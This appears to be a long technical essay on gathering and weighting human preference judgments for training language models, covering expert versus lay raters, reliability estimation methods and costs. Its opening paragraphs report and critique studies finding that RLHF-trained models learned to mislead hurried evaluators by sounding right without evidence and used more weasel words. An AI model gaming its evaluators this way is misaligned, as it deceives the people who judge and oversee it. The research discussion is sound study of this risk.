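Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary training causes this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the original code. According to their longer post on LessWrong, the model was given only the first 482 tokens (a few hundred words) of each story during training, usually too little to answer the question, and the reward model was given none of it. The model could therefore earn a high score only by sounding right. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments with the full text and a newer model that reasoned before answering, and accuracy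 rose along with the reward. When they gave the newer model the shortened text, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell during training, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original result.

The critics did not repeat the part with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common in training, and that they had deliberately limited the reward model to imitate people too hurried to check. The original study is therefore still good evidence that hurried people can accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned to argue without evidence, but it is weaker evidence that normal RLHF produces such a model. The critics accept the general risk and say it has already appeared in products trained on users' own feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF increased both satisfaction ratings and misleading language. For example, weasel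 words increased by almost 10% on questions about politics.

Raters can use citations as a shortcut too, as when Anthropic's raters preferred answers with web links that did not work. Researchers who can open the sources seem less easily swayed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between answers to scientific questions, and separated the effect of citations from that of length and content. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew on a wider variety of sources was 1.8 points more likely. Length had no significant effect. The study had no lay group for comparison, but a developer who wants raters to judge citations should at least give them the sources and enough time to open them.

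### A pilot to sort the disagreements

Before buying judgments in bulk, a developer can run a pilot to find where its experts and lay raters disagree. For example, it could have three doctors and five lay raters compare two answers to each of 200 medical questions from real users. All eight would get identically worded instructions and the same amount of time, work alone, see the answers in random order and write a sentence explaining each choice. The doctors would also mark each question as within, near or outside their expertise, as the experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) did.

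Before explaining any disagreements, the developer should check that the groups really differ. If all eight raters were right 70% of the time and made mistakes independently, the doctors' majority and the lay majority would still disagree on about 31% of the pairs. Comparing individual votes avoids this problem. For a given pair, let e be the chance that a doctor picks answer A and l the chance that a lay rater does. Then:

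(chance that a doctor and a lay rater disagree) − (average chance that two raters from the same group disagree) = (e − l)²

For example, if e is 0.9 and l is 0.5, a doctor and a lay rater disagree 50% of the time. Two doctors disagree 18% of the time and two lay raters 50%, an average of 34%. The excess is 16 percentage points, or 0.4². If the excess averages close to zero over all 200 pairs, most of the disagreement is within the groups, and treating the groups differently would achieve little.

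If the groups differ, the developer sorts each disputed pair by whether the cause is an unclear question, missing knowledge or different taste. In the case of the child's fever, the paediatrician who chose the short answer with the danger sign may have been judging safety, while the lay raters may have been judging how reassuring the answer was. To find out, the developer asks about safety and tone separately, adds any missing details, such as the child's age, and has both groups judge again. If they now agree, the question was unclear. The developer should check this first, because the other two explanations apply only if everyone was answering the same question.

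The wording and format of a question can strongly affect where raters disagree. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge answers to 720 prompts, both by scoring each answer alone and by comparing two answers. Overall agreement was similar for the two methods, but the strongly disputed items were mostly different, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that disagreement depends more on how the task is set up than on the item. With only two raters per item, however, chance would also change which items were disputed. The developer should therefore also give the original question to some new raters, to see how many disagreements disappear without rewriting.

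If the groups still disagree about safety, the lay raters may not know what the danger sign means. The developer tells them that it calls for urgent treatment, without revealing what the paediatrician chose, and asks again. Some people will change their minds just because they are asked twice or guess what the researcher wants, so other lay raters should get a true but irrelevant fact. If 45% switch after the relevant fact and 10% after the irrelevant one, the knowledge changed about 35% of the votes. Giving another group extra time but no new facts would show whether the raters had been rushed. The doctors should also see the lay raters' reasons, since a parent may have noticed that the short answer is easy to misread.

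The remaining disagreements provisionally count as differences in taste. Some will be errors, but probably not most. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu et al.) cites an analysis of two preference datasets. In those datasets, raters disagreed on over 30% of examples, and pure error explained less than a quarter of the disagreements. The raters' written reasons can help identify the errors.

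The developer should rewrite unclear questions and collect those judgments again, rely more on the doctors where lay raters lacked knowledge, and keep the groups' judgments separate where they differ in taste. A pilot of this size gives only a rough estimate of how common each cause is. If 20 of 50 disputed pairs result from missing knowledge, the estimate is 40%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The developer should repeat the pilot after major changes to the model, since fine-tuning reversed the trained readers' preference for human writing.

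## Estimating each rater's reliability without an answer key

A pilot can show that doctors and lay raters disagree about safety, but not how often each person is right. To decide how much weight to give a doctor's judgment, a developer needs to estimate that doctor's reliability, usually without an answer key. The developer can check how consistently raters judge the same item when they see it again, and how much they agree with each other. Both checks are useful only where one answer is better, not where raters differ in taste.

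### What consistency can show

The easiest check is to ask a rater the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, use checks like this to sort ratings into four types. A genuine preference reflects an attitude the rater holds. A constructed preference is formed on the spot and depends on whatever happens to stand out. A non-attitude comes from a rater who has no opinion but has to answer. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or from a rater who misreads it.

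Four proposed checks assess a rater's reliability without an answer key. Asking the same question again later can expose non-attitudes, which are answers given without a real opinion. Rewording the question can expose constructed preferences, which are formed while answering and depend on how the question is asked. Swapping the order of the two answers can catch raters who are hurrying. Comparing a rater's judgments on different items that raise the same issue shows whether the rater has a coherent position on it.

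Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, where someone had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, including one where a person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, including one where a person scored a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The researchers chose these cases for their inconsistency and classified them by their own judgment, so the cases illustrate the types but don't show how common each is.

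Ghafouri and colleagues studied rater consistency in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied within random sets of that person's scores. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The researchers report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

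The 18.6% figure probably overstates the effect of removing less consistent raters. In the detailed analysis, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. The majority verdict flipped on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (about 11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% is close to the two counts combined. The consistency measure also penalises raters who notice that some self-harm prompts are much worse than others. Removing "inconsistent" raters clearly changes the labels, but the researchers leave open whether it improves a reward model.

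On factual questions, a rater's consistency limits how reliable they can be. Suppose a rater answers a set of two-option questions twice, each time independently, and gives the same answer both times on a share s of them. The rater can then be right at most (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2 of the time. Someone who repeats 82% of their answers can be right at most 90% of the time, and someone who repeats 58% at most 70%. But high consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent and may be right 60% of the time, or 40%. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "thorough" will also pass the repetition checks.

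Repeated questions are better at detecting carelessness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, imagine a rater who judges a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest. Even careful judgments change on a fraction δ/2 of repeats, so the chance of the same answer twice is:

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If η is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the rater repeats 86% of their answers. The usual alternative is for an expert to judge some of the same pairs, but a careful rater will often disagree with the expert when most pairs are close calls. Liu and colleagues calculated that on three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 judgments per rater to separate careful raters from careless ones with reasonable confidence. Repeats generally required fewer judgments because they don't depend on how close the two answers are. Since η measures care and not knowledge,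 repeats can catch a lay rater who isn't reading, but not one who reads closely and doesn't know that an omitted symptom is dangerous.

For routine use, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20 repeats, a measured consistency of 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is precise enough to spot someone clicking at random but not to rank good raters.

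### Reliability from agreement

To learn what raters know, the developer has to compare them with each other. Suppose each question has two possible answers, either is equally likely to be right, and raters make mistakes independently. Raters 1 and 2 are right with probabilities p1 and p2. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is a12 = p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2), which rearranges to:

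(2p1 − 1)(2p2 − 1) = 2a12 − 1

If a rater is right with probability p, their edge over guessing is 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. How often two raters agree determines the product of their edges, but not each edge separately. Three raters form three pairs, which give three products of three unknown edges, so the developer can solve for each rater's edge.

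Let rater 1 be an expert and raters 2 and 3 lay raters. The expert agrees with rater 2 on 66% of questions and with rater 3 on 58%, and the lay raters agree with each other on 54%. The products of each pair's edges are therefore 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of the expert's edge, 0.64, so the expert's edge is 0.8 and their reliability is 0.9. Dividing 0.32 and 0.16 by 0.8 gives the lay raters' edges, 0.4 and 0.2, which correspond to reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6.

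The same agreement rates would also fit reliabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, with everyone usually wrong. To rule this out, the developer has to assume that the raters are mostly better than chance. The method also needs a lot of data when some raters are weak. With 100 shared questions, the 54% agreement rate has a standard error of 5 points, so the observed rate could easily fall below 50%, and the equations would then have no solution. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is half a point. If only this rate were off by that much, the estimate of the expert's reliability would still be between about 0.88 and 0.93.

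### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a more general method. It works with any number of raters and labels, and with raters who lean one way. A nervous rater, for example, may catch nearly every unsafe answer but also call half the safe ones unsafe. Each rater r therefore gets a table, or confusion matrix, whose entry C_r(k, l) is the chance that the rater reports label l when the true label is k. The algorithm starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

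1. **Estimate the answers.** For each item, the chance that the true label is k is proportional to π_k × the product, over everyone who rated the item, of C_r(k, the label r gave). Here π_k is how common label k is overall.
2. **Estimate the raters.** C_r(k, l) is the total chance of k over the items r labelled l, divided by the total chance of k over all the items r labelled. The new π_k is the average chance of k over all items.

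Suppose the same three raters answer 100 questions, and each has a single reliability instead of a full table, to keep the arithmetic short. All three agree on 39 questions, the other two outvote the expert on 15, rater 2 is outvoted on 19, and rater 3 on 27. Reliabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 would produce these counts on average. If the developer first treats the majority as correct, the expert counts as right on 85 questions, rater 2 on 81 and rater 3 on 73.

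The algorithm then repeats the first step for each question. When the expert disagrees with both lay raters, the probability of those votes is 0.15 × 0.81 × 0.73 = 0.089 if the lay raters are right, and 0.85 × 0.19 × 0.27 = 0.044 if the expert is right. The lay majority is therefore right with probability 0.089 / (0.089 + 0.044), or 67%. The table gives the results for all the questions after the first round and after the algorithm has converged.

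| Who stood alone | Questions | Majority right, first round | Majority right, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 39 | 98% | 97% |
| Expert | 15 | 67% | 28% |
| Rater 2 | 19 | 78% | 85% |
| Rater 3 | 27 | 90% | 93% |

The second step adds up how many questions each rater probably got right. For the expert, this is 39 × 0.98 + 15 × 0.33 + 19 × 0.78 + 27 × 0.90, or about 82.5, so the expert's reliability falls from 0.85 to 0.83. Rater 2's falls from 0.81 to 0.77 and rater 3's from 0.73 to 0.66, so the expert's lead grows. After many more rounds, the estimates settle at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The expert then has a 72% chance of being right on each of the 15 questions where both lay raters disagreed with the expert. A majority vote would have decided all 15 against the expert.

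### From labels to comparisons

Dawid and Skene's algorithm needs several people to label each item, but developers often have only one judgment per pair of answers. Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, gets around this by adding reliability to the Bradley-Terry model. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give its formula. If β is the rater's reliability and σ is the logistic function used in Bradley-Terry, then:

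P(rater picks A) = β σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − β) σ(s_B − s_A)

If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, a perfect rater picks A 88% of the time. A rater with β = 0.9 picks it 80% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 picks at random. Crowd-BT can estimate two raters' reliability even if they never judge the same pair, because their judgments of other pairs help set the scores of the same answers. According to Shejole and colleagues, though, it needs some questions with known answers to set its first estimates of β.

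One method puts each rater's reliability, β, inside the logistic function: P(rater picks A) = σ(β(s_A − s_B)). β ranges from 1 for an ideal rater, through 0 for a random one, to −1 for one who systematically reverses the answers. In its developers' experiments, the method outperformed those they compared it with and still performed well when many raters were spammers.

The two formulas describe different kinds of unreliability. In Crowd-BT, a rater with β = 0.9 gets about 10% of even the most obvious pairs wrong, like someone who sometimes clicks the wrong button. In the second formula, a rater with β = 0.5 often gets close pairs wrong but picks the better answer 95% of the time when the gap is 6 points. Neither formula describes a lay rater who judges most answers well but never notices a dangerous drug interaction, however serious it is.

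### Learning reliability while training the model

Some newer methods estimate reliability while they train the language model, using the model's own predictions in place of other raters' votes. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, do this for comparisons. If the model gives the chosen answer a probability m of being better, and the rater's current reliability is η, the chance that the judgment is correct is:

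w = mη / (mη + (1 − m)(1 − η))

Each rater's new reliability is the average of w over their judgments. Suppose a rater with η = 0.9 picks an answer to which the model gives 80% probability. w is then 97%, and training treats the judgment as almost certain. If the model gives the chosen answer only 5%, w is 32%, so that training step pulls the model's probability towards 32%, whereas ordinary training would pull it towards 100%.

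Cao and colleagues tested this method on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 human raters. Compared with ordinary DPO, it raised Llama 3 8B's win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% on a test that corrects for answer length, and Mistral 7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. Another language model judged the answers, so experts might not see the same gain. The method is particularly risky for expert judgments, because they are most valuable where the model is wrong, which is where the method treats them as least reliable. Cao and colleagues accept that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to treat wrong judgments as reliable, though they did not see this in their experiments.

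Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, apply a similar idea to questions with K fixed labels. REALM treats each rater's label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess:

P(rater gives label y) = β × (the model's probability of y) + (1 − β)/K

In one test, the model was trained to recognise personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. It was 93.5% accurate when trained with REALM on all the raters' labels, compared with 91.6% when trained on labels from Dawid and Skene's algorithm and 84.9% on majority votes. With only one label per comment, which is too few for Dawid and Skene's algorithm, REALM reached 92.4% and ordinary training 84.7%. The test favoured REALM because the researchers had deliberately combined the best and worst raters in the dataset. REALM made almost no difference on a set of emotion labels from uniformly trained raters, so a developer whose raters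 are all about equally good would gain little from it.

REALM's estimates of rater reliability, β, were poor for questions with two possible answers, the form most comparisons take. In simulations with three to five options, raters who were right 90% of the time got a β between 0.81 and 0.99. With two options, one such rater got 0.28, which by REALM's formula means being right only 64% of the time even when the model is certain. REALM still ranked the raters correctly and made the model more accurate, so β is safer for ranking raters than for estimating how often they are right.

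Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater a trust value that can be negative. Their method follows raters with positive values, ignores those near zero and inverts the judgments of those with negative values. It could recover useful information from a rater who misread the instructions and always picked the worse answer. They tested it on simulated raters, mostly in robot-control tasks and not with language models. It learned the correct ranking in all 200 runs of one experiment with three reliable raters and one who reversed every preference, but it learned the opposite ranking in all 200 runs when only one rater was reliable and the other three reversed every preference.

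The method can fail like this because reversing all the scores and trust values leaves its predictions unchanged, so the larger group determines which version it learns. This makes the method risky for combining experts with lay raters, who usually outnumber them. For example, trained and general readers had opposite preferences about the quality of prompted AI fiction. With enough general readers, the method could treat a trained reader's choice of one text as evidence that the other is better.

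### When lay raters share a mistake

Shared errors can badly distort estimates that rely on agreement. Suppose the two lay raters are both drawn to answers with many links, and therefore agree with each other on 80% of questions instead of 54%. They are still right 70% and 60% of the time, and still agree with the expert on 66% and 58%. The third product is now 2 × 0.80 − 1, or 0.60, and the same equations give:

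- **Expert:** the squared edge is 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.60 = 0.085, so the estimated reliability is 0.65 instead of 0.9.
- **Rater 2:** the squared edge is 0.32 × 0.60 / 0.16 = 1.2, so the estimate is 1.05 instead of 0.7. This is impossible, and a program that caps estimates at 1 would treat rater 2 as infallible.
- **Rater 3:** the squared edge is 0.16 × 0.60 / 0.32 = 0.30, so the estimate is 0.77 instead of 0.6.

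The developer can at least tell from the impossible number that something is wrong. If the lay raters agreed on 70% of questions, the estimates would be 0.68 for the expert, 0.95 for rater 2 and 0.72 for rater 3, which all look plausible. Collecting more judgments from the same three people would make these wrong estimates more precise without correcting them.

A majority of bad raters can do similar damage without sharing a cue. Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated three raters answering questions with four options. One rater was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%. A model trained on the labels from Dawid and Skene's algorithm scored 19.4%, worse than guessing. Training on majority votes gave 43.0%, and training with REALM gave 56.6%. Real lay raters are rarely that bad overall, but they might be on questions where a cue points to the wrong answer.

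### Correcting the estimates

A few verified answers can correct much of this error. If pharmacists look up the correct doses for 30 questions, an expert who is right 90% of the time should get about 27 of them, compared with about 20 for one who is right 65% of the time. Once the developer has used these questions to estimate the expert's reliability at 0.9, the lay raters' agreement with each other no longer affects the estimates. Dividing 0.32 and 0.16 by the expert's edge of 0.8 again gives the lay raters edges of 0.4 and 0.2, or reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, which are correct despite the shared errors. Independent raters with those reliabilities would agree on 54% of questions, so the gap between that and the observed 80% shows how strongly their errors are linked.

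This works as long as the expert doesn't make the same mistakes as the lay raters. Small errors in the expert's figure do little harm. If the developer put that figure at 0.85, the lay estimates would be 0.73 and 0.61. The verified questions also rule out the mirror-image solution in which everyone is usually wrong.

Developers can also model the misleading cue. Shejole and colleagues describe Factor-BT, a 2019 method in which a rater sometimes judges by quality and sometimes by an irrelevant feature, such as an answer's position on the screen. A developer could add the number of links as a feature, but would first have to suspect that links sway raters. Length is harder to handle because a longer answer may be better. Once the developer knows the cue, it may be simpler to change the task, for example by hiding the links or giving raters time to open them.

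If the developer has no particular cue in mind, a fourth rater makes it possible to test for shared errors. Write d12 for 2a12 − 1, and so on for the other pairs. If all four raters make mistakes independently, then:

d12 × d34 = d13 × d24 = d14 × d23

Suppose rater 4 is a second expert with a reliability of 0.8, and the lay raters agree on 70% of questions. The first two products are both 0.038, but the third is 0.19, so some raters' errors are linked. The test doesn't show which raters these are. The lay raters may share mistakes, or the experts may share mistakes and be right only 68% and 63% of the time, while the lay raters are right 95% and 72% of the time. The agreement rates fit both explanations equally well. Experts who trained at the same hospital could share a mistake, so the developer still needs some verified answers to tell which pair's errors are linked.

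Estimating reliability separately for each topic can also help. If a pharmacist is right on 95% of questions about doses and 60% of questions about clarity, the average over an equal mix is 77.5%, which is too low for doses and too high for clarity. Ghiasvand and colleagues extended REALM to learn a separate β for each rater on each set of questions. In one simulation, each of three raters was reliable on only one of three sets, and the largest model reached 61.4% accuracy with REALM and 54.9% with ordinary training. The developer knew which set each question came from, which is harder to determine when a user asks about doses and side effects in the same message.

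Estimating reliability separately for each topic also takes more data. If a rater's 400 judgments cover ten topics, each estimate uses about 40 of them. An estimated reliability of 0.8 would then have a standard error of about 6 percentage points even with an answer key, and usually more without one. It is therefore safer to choose a few broad topics on which the pilot found that experts and lay raters differed than to use many narrow ones.

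## Weighting votes and choosing which questions need an expert

Once a developer has estimated how often each rater is right, it can give the more reliable raters more weight. If a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and raters make mistakes independently, a simple formula gives the best weights. But lay raters often make the same mistakes, and expert time is expensive, so the developer also has to decide which questions an expert should see.

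### The best weights for independent votes

Suppose that answers A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. A rater with reliability p picks A with probability p if A is better and 1 − p if it isn't, so a vote for A multiplies the odds in its favour by p/(1 − p). A vote for B divides the odds by the same factor for that rater. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each vote then counts for:

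w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The developer adds up the weights on each side and chooses the answer with the larger total. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer mistakes under these assumptions, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013) recount in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. Shapley and Grofman published the same rule in 1984.

An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln 9, or 2.20. A lay rater who is right 65% of the time gets 0.62. If the expert picks A and three lay raters pick B, the lay raters' weights total 1.86, so A is still more likely to be right, at 58%. If a fourth lay rater also picks B, their total rises to 2.48 and B becomes more likely, at 57%. Both results are close, so the developer might train the reward model towards these probabilities instead of simply recording one answer as the winner.

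In this example, a weighted vote of the expert and the four lay raters is right 90.4% of the time, only slightly better than the expert alone at 90%. Giving all five an equal vote lowers the figure to 84%, so a developer who weighted everyone equally would have done better to ask only the expert. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), a paper on combining answers from language models, proves that equal votes are best when everyone is equally reliable.

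The same paper's formulas cover questions with more than two options. If there are K options and errors are spread evenly among the wrong ones, a rater's weight becomes ln((K − 1)p / (1 − p)). With four options, the expert's weight is 3.30 and a lay rater's is 1.72. Two lay raters who agree now outvote the expert, because two people rarely pick the same wrong option by chance.

Developers only have estimates of p, and the formula can produce badly wrong weights when those estimates come from few checked questions. A rater who got all ten checked questions right would have an estimated reliability of 100% and an infinite weight. One common remedy is to add an imaginary right answer and an imaginary wrong one to each rater's record. A rater with ten out of ten then gets a weight of ln(11/1), or 2.40, and a rater with a hundred out of a hundred gets 4.62.

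Berend and Kontorovich also analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated reliability minus one half, which works even with a single checked answer per rater. It would give the expert 0.40 and each lay rater 0.15, so three lay raters would outvote the expert. They point out that this rule can't take advantage of one highly competent rater as the log-odds rule does.

### When lay raters make the same mistakes

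If lay raters are each right 65% of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority vote of 17 lay raters matches the expert's 90% accuracy, while a majority vote of 15 is right 89% of the time. The figure of 17 depends completely on independence, which Berend and Kontorovich describe as the only truly restrictive assumption behind the optimal weights.

Let v be the variance of a single vote, counted as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The share of n independent raters who are right has a variance of v/n. If the votes of every two raters have a correlation of r, the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which is what a smaller number of independent votes would produce:

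effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, 17 votes are equivalent to 17/4.2, or about four, independent votes. A hundred votes are equivalent to 4.8, and adding more can never raise the effective number above 1/r, or five. The effective number describes variance and is only a rough guide to how often the majority is right. In the beta-binomial model, a standard way to represent votes with this kind of correlation, the majority of even an unlimited crowd of these lay raters would be right on only about 75% of questions.

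A correlation of 0.2 is easy to miss. Independent raters with a reliability of 0.65 would agree with each other on 54.5% of questions. With r = 0.2, they would agree on 63.6%. If a developer knows p from verified answers and observes an agreement rate of a, it can calculate the correlation as:

r = 1 − (1 − a) / (2p(1 − p))

It can then reduce the lay raters' combined weight. At r = 0.2, four lay raters are worth 2.5 independent votes, so a rough correction lowers their total from 2.48 to 1.55. The expert's weight of 2.20 is now greater than theirs combined.

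### What a matching crowd costs

If each comparison takes six minutes, one lay judgment costs $1.50 at $15 an hour, the median for American data workers in the 2025 survey. The table shows how many independent lay raters it takes to match, to the nearest percentage point, an expert who is right 90% of the time.

| Lay reliability | Lay raters needed | Cost per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 | $4.50 |
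| 0.70 | 9 | $13.50 |
| 0.65 | 17 | $25.50 |
| 0.60 | about 40 | about $60 |

An expert costs $8.60 per comparison at Mercor's January average of $86 an hour, and $30 at the $300 an hour Surge AI advertised for law, medicine and finance. At a lay reliability of 0.65, the crowd is slightly cheaper than the $300 expert and three times as expensive as the $86 one. If the developer hires generalists with degrees at $55 an hour and they are no more reliable, 17 of them cost $93.50 per comparison. At the pay Kenyan labelers receive, the crowd would be much cheaper than an expert.

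These estimates leave out recruitment, platform fees and review, and an expert may need more or less than six minutes. Lay reliability is the larger uncertainty, since a drop from 0.70 to 0.60 more than quadruples the cost. If lay raters have a reliability of 0.65 and their mistakes are correlated at 0.2, no number of them can match the expert.

### Crowds and experts in practice

Lay raters did well in an early test of crowdwork. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to repeat five language tasks that experts had already done. In one task, ten workers rated each of 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive it was overall. These ratings have no correct answers, so the researchers measured how closely they tracked the ratings of other experts. On average, four lay ratings combined did as well as one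 expert's. Two were enough for anger, disgust or sadness, but surprise required nine, and ten were not quite enough for fear.

Other tasks had definite answers. The majority answer from ten workers was right 90% of the time about whether one sentence followed from another, and 94% of the time about which of two events came first. When workers chose the meaning of "president" in 177 passages, their majority answer differed from the expert label only once, where the expert label wrongly identified the Egyptian president as the head of a company.

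Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the headline ratings. On five of the seven scales, the program did better when trained on one lay rating per headline than on one expert's ratings of all the headlines. They suggest that a single rater's biases affect the whole dataset, while those of several raters partly cancel. This is a reason to divide training comparisons among many people, experts included. But any fluent reader can judge a headline, so the result probably applies much better to judging the tone of a chatbot's answer than to judging its medical or legal content.

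Professional fact-checkers have more of an advantage over the public. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook had selected, many because its systems suspected they were misleading. Three fact-checkers researched each article. The 1,128 lay raters saw only headlines and opening lines, and spent about 36 seconds on each. The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. When lay raters could see the publisher's name, the average rating of eight of them correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower. With 22 lay raters, the correlation was 0.66.

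This comparison slightly overstates the crowd's performance. The 0.62 is a correlation between individual fact-checkers, but the crowd's ratings were compared with the average of three fact-checkers, which is less noisy. If all fact-checkers correlate with each other at 0.62, a fourth would correlate with the average of the other three at about 0.72, so even 22 lay raters do somewhat worse than one professional. Lay ratings are still very cheap. Ten cost about $0.90 in 2020 and would cost about $1.50 if raters were paid $15 an hour.

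The crowd was least accurate when the fact-checkers disagreed. Given one true article and one that wasn't, a crowd of 26 lay raters rated the true one higher at least 90% of the time if the fact-checkers had been unanimous, but only 74% to 78% of the time if they had not. Using only lay raters with more political knowledge roughly halved the number of raters needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with each other, but did not significantly improve a large crowd's results.

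Social media companies have since moved towards fact-checking by crowds. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its expert fact-checking with notes written by users, according to *Trust the crowd*. Users of these systems choose what to check, and they more often check claims by people with opposing views. Allen and colleagues assigned articles at random, and a developer would be wise to assign comparisons at random too.

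*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016) had the firmest standard of the three studies because it checked forecasts against a measured outcome. Nearly 10,000 people had pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, under 18 kinds of payment or encouragement. Forecasters saw the average scores for three of these and predicted the other 15, which averaged 1,941 points. The table gives the average error in points.

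| Forecasters | One person | Average of 5 | Average of 20 | Average of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 academic experts | 169 | 114 | 99 | 93 |
| 762 online workers | 272 | 173 | 151 | 147 |

Five online workers together were about as accurate as one expert, but all 762 together were less accurate than five experts. The workers tended to underestimate the participants' effort, and averaging their predictions could not remove this shared error.

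The online workers did better than the experts when DellaVigna and Pope looked only at the order of the 15 results. The workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the true order, compared with 0.83 for the experts. This is encouraging for developers who ask raters to compare answers, since a bias that lowers both answers' scores equally doesn't affect which is higher. A preference for long answers doesn't cancel out, because it favours the longer one.

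Credentials were a poor guide to accuracy in this study. Professors were no more accurate than doctoral students, and having published on a topic did not help. Performance on a test question predicted accuracy better. Non-experts who were 100 points closer on one simple forecast were on average about 30 points closer on the others, while for experts the difference was 9 points. A developer should therefore weight votes by measured performance where possible.

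None of these studies involved long texts. An 800-word answer about a tenancy dispute may contain twenty claims, and hurried lay raters may all rely on the same signs of quality. The models have also improved. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) cites evidence that reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best judgments can improve them further. A crowd that matches an expert on headlines may therefore teach a current model little about facts, though it can still report what ordinary readers like.

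### Asking the right expert

The pharmacist who is right on 95% of questions about doses and 60% of questions about clarity should have a weight of 2.94 for doses and 0.41 for clarity. If the developer uses her average reliability instead, her weight is 1.24 for both, and three lay raters with weights of 0.62 each can outvote her on a dose.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, use that name for the difficulty of learning from raters who know different things. They start from the formula that puts a rater's reliability, β, inside the logistic function, but let β depend on the pair of items as well as the rater:

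P(rater picks A) = σ(β(A, B) × (s_A − s_B))

A higher β means fewer mistakes. The researchers simulated four raters with different specialisms, who taught one program to balance a pole on a cart and another to make a figure walk. When a randomly chosen rater judged each pair, the programs scored 396 out of 1,000 on the pole task and 259 on walking. When the rater who knew most about each pair judged it, they scored 756 and 890. The pole scores varied widely over only five runs, so the gain in walking is more convincing.

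Some pairs were outside every rater's specialism. This could also happen with chatbots, for example when a user asks whether an employer can dismiss them for taking a certain drug, and one answer is better on the law and the other on the drug. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried comparing similar behaviours, which avoids many such pairs. The walking score rose to 950, but the pole score fell to 580, possibly because similar pairs were less informative. The programs were also given each rater's true expertise, which no developer knows. A developer would have to estimate expertise from verified answers and choose experts by broad topic.

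The most reliable rater may cost too much. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) studies programs that choose at each step whether to act on the information they have or pay to ask a particular rater. In its main example, a program recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors, one of them highly accurate, which kinds of paper are more relevant to the student.

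Asking a less accurate professor is sometimes more useful. Suppose A is better than B by either 1 point or 3. A nearly perfect rater picks A almost every time in both cases, so their votes reveal only the order. A rater with β = 0.5 picks A 62% of the time if the gap is 1 and 82% if it is 3, so repeated votes also reveal the size of the gap. The program needs the size because each conference offers a different mixture of papers. This works only if raters make more mistakes on closer pairs, and raters who share a bias would give a misleading estimate of the gap.

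Across 20 simulated versions of the task, the program that chose when and whom to ask earned more than programs that asked one professor for a fixed period and then stopped. It also did better than a version that chose when to ask but not whom. In a second simulation, about testing vaccines, a program that never paid for a test never identified which vaccine worked best, though it earned slightly more than the program that chose its tests.

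### Sending only the hard questions to experts

A developer can apply the same reasoning without a planning program by asking lay raters first and an expert only when the answer remains doubtful. Suppose three independent lay raters, each right 65% of the time, judge a pair. If they all agree, they have an 86.5% chance of being right. If they split two to one, the majority has a 65% chance. Following an expert who is right 90% of the time would add about 3.5 points after a unanimous vote and 25 after a split one. If the expert costs $30, asking is worthwhile after a split vote when a wrong label would cost more than $120, and after a unanimous vote only when it would cost more than about $860.

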